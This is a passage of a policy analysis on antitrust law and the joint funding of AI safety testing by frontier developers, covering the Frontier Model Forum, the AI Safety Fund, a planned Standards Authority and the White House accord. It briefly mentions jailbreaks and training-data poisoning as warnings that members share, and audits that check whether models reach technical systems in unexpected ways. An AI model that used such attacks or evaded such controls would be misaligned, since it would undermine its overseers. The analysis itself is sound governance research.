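In the EU, Commission Regulation 2023/1066 exempts certain categories of joint research agreement in advance, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading developers would probably exceed that limit and have to justify their agreement individually. According to the regulation, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. One developer's biologists working with another's security engineers would fit that description better than three companies paying for the same repairs.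 Information exchange is also risky, because EU officials can pursue it without proving that the companies made a formal agreement, according to Mayer Brown.

### Felstead's proposals

Felstead suggests two changes to the law and two steps that officials could take without Congress.

Congress could amend the act on joint research to permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. It could also create an exemption for exchanging information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, modeled on the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

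The agencies could issue new guidelines that either include a safe harbour for AI safety research or confirm that the rule of reason applies. Developers could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review, in which the department examines a proposed project and says that it doesn't intend to sue, says that it will sue, or declines to state its intentions. A favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions.

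Shared upkeep restricts nobody's output, so it doesn't need the amendment on pauses. Guidelines or a favourable review would probably be enough. The agencies already gave some reassurance about threat-reporting channels in 2014, when they said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI safety but notes that it doesn't necessarily cover coordination over the speed of development or the timing of releases.

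### The dispute over an exemption

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He accused them of seeking barriers to entry that would protect their position. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

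The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

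Two days after Ferguson's speech, Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting but that none had asked for one. The department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

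OpenAI's statement is compatible with these requests, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, while the reported exemption would cover slowing down. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division before Woodward, made much the same distinction. Mondaq quotes him as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

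Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that new safety rules would burden newcomers far more than established companies, and that open-source models may be the competition Anthropic and OpenAI have most to fear.

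The developers reply that they are accepting limits on themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led to accusations of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reports that Lehane compared the companies' cooperation with safety work among airlines and said any industry standards would "complement — not replace" federal safeguards.

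Relief for small companies answers only part of Ferguson's charge. A start-up that builds on other companies' models would benefit, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would face all the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade that addresses this problem more directly. Developers could claim a safe harbour for cooperation on safety and security only if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Rivals could then build on those models, though the developers would lose some control over how the models are used.

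### How far the law stands in the way

American competition law probably prevents very little of what shared upkeep requires. It would forbid agreements on prices and probably joint limits on releases, but a repair contract needs neither. Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies.

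Legal uncertainty is a bigger obstacle, and federal guidance can't remove it entirely because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. Primack (2026), in *DOJ pushes back against state antitrust enforcement*, describes state attorneys general as the country's top antitrust enforcers. Courts may find federal guidance persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Even a small risk of being sued can outweigh the savings from sharing maintenance. Suppose a lawsuit would cost each developer $20 million to defend. In the earlier example, sharing routine maintenance saved each developer $0.6 million a year, so a 3% yearly chance of a lawsuit would cancel the benefit. Sharing a $6 million test suite among three developers saved each of them $4 million, so the chance of a lawsuit would have to reach 20% to cancel that benefit. Legal uncertainty therefore matters most for routine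 maintenance, even though it is the part of the arrangement least likely to break the law.

There is little direct evidence that this fear has stopped developers from sharing upkeep. Felstead relies largely on Anthropic's requests for clearer rules, and Anthropic has a reason to stress the legal risk because it might benefit from an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any exemption. Felstead suggests that they may have limited themselves to public models for fear of regulators, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain this just as well.

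Developers could find out how serious the legal risk is by drafting a maintenance contract and asking the Department of Justice to review it. A favourable answer would be most likely if they began with an open-source framework such as Inspect, because rivals outside the group would receive the same repairs and no member would have to reveal anything about an unreleased model.

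## What developers have jointly paid for so far

Frontier developers have already pooled money for AI safety without a special exemption from competition law. They have jointly paid for research grants, a small permanent staff and repairs to open-source software, and in September 2026 three of them were planning a standards body. How close these efforts come to shared upkeep of safety infrastructure depends on what the companies pooled, how they divided the costs and who controls the money.

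### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. In those years, 55% to 61% of the Forum's spending went to programmes and 35% to 42% to administration. Even if the Forum spent all its 2025 revenue, less than $2 million went to programmes that year.

The annual report doesn't break down revenue by member or explain how dues are set. If the six members provided all of the 2025 revenue in equal shares, each paid $500,000. A seventh payment of that size could have covered about a year of maintaining the Inspect Evals library at its 2025 rate.

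To join the Forum, a company has to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Each member has one of its own staff on the board, so the companies that benefit from the Forum also govern it. Four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. That suits a body that mostly agrees on definitions and good practice, but a maintenance contract would also need engineers from the teams that use the tools.

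Much of the Forum's output is guidance. Its biology programme published a classification of biological safety tests in December 2024. Three months later it proposed three levels of disclosure for the results, which would be made public, shared only with trusted experts, or kept within the company. In May 2025 it described a threshold beyond which a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Each developer still pays to maintain its own tests, but guidance like this could make those tests more alike and so give developers more to maintain together. A shared maintenance team could also use the disclosure levels to decide whom to tell about a fault in a secret test.

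The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 comes closer to shared infrastructure. It covers three kinds of warning:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way to poison training data
- threats, such as a group trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons

The Forum also developed a secure channel for passing on these warnings. Each company presumably uses its own monitoring systems to find problems, then reports them through the channel. If members' dues pay to run it, the arrangement meets the definition of shared upkeep except that it has no published rule for dividing the bill.

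Members would contribute more than dues, though. A developer that reports ten attacks and hears about two gives more information than it gets, even if everyone pays the same. A member could also pay in full and still free ride by keeping its own discoveries secret. The channel's value therefore depends on whether members share what they discover, which the Forum would find much harder to check than whether they have paid.

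### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has been larger than the Forum's own budget. The annual report describes it as a $12 million initiative. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The page doesn't list how much each donor gave, so it is unclear whether the developers or the philanthropists paid more.

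The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, an average of about $330,000 each. In November 2025 it awarded more than $5.2 million to another 11, an average of about $470,000. The two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to research.

Some of the grants paid for new tests. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio developed. Many of its questions include original photographs and microscope images, so a model has to interpret them as well as recall facts. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights for a collection of about 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons. Nemesys organised the prompts around the steps an attacker would have to complete, so that testers can see where a model would help most. At the time of the annual report, the collection was still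 awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

Under the definition, the donors jointly acquired these tests. The annual report mentions no budget for maintaining them, and somebody will have to pay again when questions leak or become too easy. The virology test is available to safety teams generally, so Amazon and Meta can presumably use it although the fund lists neither as a donor. This small-scale free riding evidently didn't stop the other four from paying.

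The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, took over. The developers' association now runs a fund meant to support independent research on their products. Nothing in the Forum's account suggests that the donors wanted this, but it shows how easily a fund can lose its independence from its donors when that independence depends on a single outside organisation.

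### Repairing common software

The largest of these payments went to software that has no special connection with AI safety. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced grants totaling $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to improve the security of open-source software. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent company, so the seven donors belong to five corporate groups. That total is more than four times the Forum's 2025 revenue.

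The donors' own products had helped create the problem. AI tools can find software flaws quickly, and open-source maintainers now receive far more reports than they can handle. For each report, a maintainer has to check whether the flaw is real, judge its severity, then write and test a fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that grant money alone would not solve this and that overworked maintainers need help sorting through the reports. Inspect Evals had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since it spent nearly all of its budget on people's time.

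Two security programmes within the Linux Foundation, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega pays for security audits and places experts in important projects. It had already made more than 70 grants, worth over $20 million in total. The Open Source Security Foundation brings together companies and individuals working on open-source security.

AWS gave $2.5 million, the only individual contribution the announcement specifies. This is exactly a fifth of the total, which is what each of the five corporate groups would pay under an equal split. The Linux Foundation doesn't mention an equal split, however, and the match may be a coincidence.

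These grants are close to shared upkeep. Each company uses its own copies of the software as it likes, and together they pay for repairs that all of them need and everyone else gets free. AWS, Google and Microsoft had also supported Alpha-Omega four years earlier, so their funding is a better example of continued payment than the three-year pledges that followed Heartbleed.

Evaluation tools benefit only indirectly from these grants. Inspect relies on Python packages that other people write, and AWS credits Alpha-Omega with helping to repair critical flaws in PyPI, the main public repository of such packages. An attacker who tampered with a package there could get into a test system. But the grants don't pay anyone to update a benchmark or check its answers. The donors have a stronger commercial reason to maintain general software than to maintain tests, because their products depend on that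 software and a flaw in it could expose their customers.

### The planned Standards Authority

The idea of a joint standards body for frontier AI came partly from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he proposed one in July 2026. He wanted the American government to back it and compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

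By then the plan for government backing was in trouble. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a draft executive order that failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same events, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

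The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to the September reports, its leadership, membership and powers were all unsettled. In early December, the intended launch period had only just begun.

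The Standards Authority would have several tasks, according to 李:

1. It would support outside testing of models before release.
2. It would write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
3. It would specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
4. It would certify independent auditors.
5. It would set the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation.

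The working group had not agreed whether the body should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this work. Some members wanted further tests because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat reports similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's expertise and funding. Nobody had settled how the body and CAISI would divide the work.

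This choice would largely determine the cost. A body that only writes standards needs meeting rooms and a modest expert staff. A body that tests frontier models also needs secure computers and people to regularh write and grade new, difficult tasks. Developers would share upkeep only if the Standards Authority also maintained software or test material that they kept and ran themselves. If it only wrote standards, each developer would still maintain its own tests, and if it did the testing, it would probably own the tools itself, as a joint laboratory does.

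李's account names candidates for several posts but gives no budget and no rule for dividing the cost. FINRA charges fees to the firms it regulates, so a body on the same model would presumably depend on its members too. But a federal agency supervises FINRA, and American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. A developer that disliked its bill could leave a voluntary body at any time. Stan notes that the plan did not specify the body's enforcement powers.

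Limited membership could be another financial problem. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be part of the first evaluations, though they might be included later if their models became capable enough. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for standards and published them, Meta could use them without contributing. Keeping the standards private would prevent this but strengthen the suspicion some people in the industry already have that the body would shut out competitors.

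One person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work was more sceptical of the new body. The person argued that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Forum already identifies best practices and supports the development of standards, so the new body would need a clear reason to exist alongside it, most obviously testing models.

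### Separate auditors under the White House accord

By contrast, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 has each signatory oversee its own models and arrange its own outside audit. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

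The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

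The Standard reports that the controls should cover models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that the models don't get into technical systems in unexpected ways. All six companies therefore need to check for much the same behaviour. Suppose an auditor needs $1 million to build the tools and another $0.5 million to apply them to one company. Six auditors working separately would cost $9 million. If they shared one set of tools, the total would be $4 million, and no company would have to see another's results.

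The signatories have promised to meet regularly to discuss standards, so common tools may come later. But the companies had only four weeks after the December meeting to hire their auditors, which left little time to negotiate jointly. Separate contracts also raise fewer competition-law questions. Andrew Ferguson, who had criticised AI companies for seeking an antitrust exemption, is one of the task force's vice chairs, though that may not have influenced the accord's design.

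Two companies might still choose the same auditor, but with separate contracts they would have a common supplier rather than shared upkeep.

The five arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the companies pooled | Who pays, and by what rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff, guidance and a channel for warnings | Industry supporters; the annual report gives no division | A board of members' staff |
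| AI Safety Fund | The purchase of research and new tests | Four developers and philanthropic donors; the fund's page lists no individual sums | The Meridian Institute at first, the Forum since 2025 |
| Linux Foundation grants | Upkeep of general open-source software | Five corporate groups; AWS gave $2.5 million, with no stated rule | Two programmes within the Linux Foundation |
| Standards Authority (as planned in September 2026) | Standards and perhaps testing | Not specified in the plan as reported | Leadership still under discussion |
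| White House accord | Neither purchase nor upkeep | Each company pays its own auditor | Each company, with a committee of its board |

Developers have jointly paid for little of the upkeep of evaluation software. AISI has paid for most of the upkeep of Inspect, and charitable donors have helped fund Inspect Evals.

### When developers pay for tests of their own models

A developer that helps pay for a test has an incentive to do well on it. So do its competitors, and since a hard test could embarrass all of them, their rivalry may do little to keep the test rigorous.

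The developers could make their models look safer without falsifying anything. If a maintenance team looks after 100 scenarios designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a model behaves dangerously in ten, removing five of those ten as unrealistic lowers the failure rate from 10% to 5.3%. Some scenarios really are unrealistic, just as many SWE-bench tasks really were broken, so outsiders might not be able to tell a justified removal from a self-serving one. The team would have much less room to make a model look safer by fixing a sandbox than by deciding which scenarios are faulty.

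Developers could also weaken a test by limiting what the testers can see, even if they have no wish to hide a dangerous model. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them. thezvi welcomes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but writes that developers are giving evaluators less access than they promised, because they also have intellectual property to protect.

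thezvi also doubts that independent audits of companies' risk reports would accomplish much by themselves. It is hard to write requirements for such a report that an unwilling company couldn't satisfy on paper, and thezvi accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law while keeping another that it takes more seriously. On this view, the quality of an audit depends on who can reject a report and what happens next, and common testing software doesn't change either of these.

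Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight, so the comparison with FINRA doesn't settle the matter in the developers' favour. Amodei concedes something similar in a passage that thezvi quotes, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

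### Money that donors can't easily withdraw

Long commitments would make it harder for a developer to punish a test team for an unwelcome result. Suppose six members each pay $0.5 million towards a $3 million annual budget. If they all decide each December whether to continue, the team could lose all its funding at once. If each commits for three years and two commitments expire each year, only $1 million comes up for renewal each year. A member unhappy with a result could withdraw only its own sixth of the budget, and might have to wait up to three years to do so.

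This conflicts with the need for short contracts when tests go out of date quickly. The most practical arrangement for upkeep combined a long contract for the framework with a renewal fund that members could leave each year. But the renewal fund pays for the questions, which determine how a model scores, so developers would have the most financial influence over the part of the test where influence does the most harm. They could reduce this influence by paying each year's contribution into the fund in advance and giving an outsider sole authority to spend it.

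The Forum's directors all work for its members, so an independent board would help. The oil-spill industry separates the companies that pay from the organisation that responds, and the Linux Foundation's donors let its security programmes manage their grants. A similar structure for tests would let developers set the total budget while outsiders chose the questions, decided which ones were faulty and published a reason for every removal.

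Suitable outsiders may be hard to find, because people who understand frontier models well often have connections to the companies that make them. The possible scientific advisers for the Standards Authority included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and is on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know a great deal about dangerous capabilities, but METR could need certification from the Standards Authority, and Christiano would be helping to set standards for OpenAI. 李 notes that the working group had not yet formally approached some of its candidates. Rules about when an adviser must withdraw from a decision would probably be more realistic than looking for people with no connections.

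Evaluators can also depend on developers without taking a fee. The credits stolen from METR were a gift from the developer of the model they paid for. An evaluator that relies on such gifts, or on early access to unreleased models, could lose them if it annoys the company. A common fund could buy credits for several evaluators, so that none had to ask a particular developer for help.

### Public money

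Government funding removes most of these conflicts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would make a new Commerce Department regulator responsible for evaluating advanced models. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

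A government tester has no reason to want a developer to pass, but it may have too little money. Doubts about CAISI's resources were one argument for a private body. In Britain, the maintainers of Inspect Evals expected much less from AISI than they had asked for. Legislation is also slow. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the 10.8-month life of the test suite in the earlier example.

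Public and private money could also be combined through a compulsory fee, paid by developers to a public body that chose and maintained the tests. Developers would then bear the cost without controlling the spending. The fee would also end free riding, because no developer above the threshold could refuse to pay. The present voluntary arrangements fall far short of this, and the administration that negotiated the accord has opposed federal legislation.

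### Common tests and common blind spots

Independent control wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. If every developer uses the same test and nobody thought to include a particular danger, every developer will miss it.

Suppose three developers' models all have the same danger, and any given test suite has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developers share one suite, there is a 20% chance that all three miss the danger and an 80% chance that none does. If each has its own suite and the suites fail independently, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 49%. Each developer has a 20% chance of missing it either way, but sharing a suite makes the failures happen together. This matters most if a single careful developer could have noticed the danger and warned the others.

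Separate suites protect a developer much better if it can run all of them. The chance that every suite misses the danger is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

where n is the number of suites, c is the chance that everyone in the field overlooks the danger, and q is the chance that one suite misses it for reasons of its own. If the suites have no mistakes in common, c is zero and q is 20%. Two suites then miss the danger 4% of the time and three miss it 0.8% of the time.

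Real suites are unlikely to be that independent. Their designers read the same research, hire from the same small group of experts and test their questions on the same models. Suppose half of the 20% comes from such common causes, so that c is 10% and q is about 11%. Two suites would both miss the danger 11.1% of the time. A third would reduce this only to 10.1%, because adding suites doesn't catch dangers that all the designers have overlooked.

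Developers can use pooled money to buy this protection. In the earlier example, three developers each paid $6 million for their own suite. If they shared two competing suites instead, each would pay $4 million and could test its models on both. That is twice the $2 million cost of sharing a single suite, but a third less than paying for a separate one. The two teams should have different staff and methods, and neither should see the other's questions.

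The AI Safety Fund has paid for a small amount of work on biological tests by two groups, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. SecureBio asked about practical problems in virus laboratories, while Nemesys covered the stages of a bacterial attack. Neither set of tests was designed as a check on the other, but a developer that used both would depend less on one group's idea of what matters. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, which was useful for the same reason.

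A shared framework can also undermine competing suites, because a fault that makes models look safer than they are would distort the results of both, however different their questions. The developers could guard against this by running a small sample of tasks on a second framework and comparing the scores. Maintaining the second framework would use up some of the savings, but it could be basic, since it would only need to run the sample.
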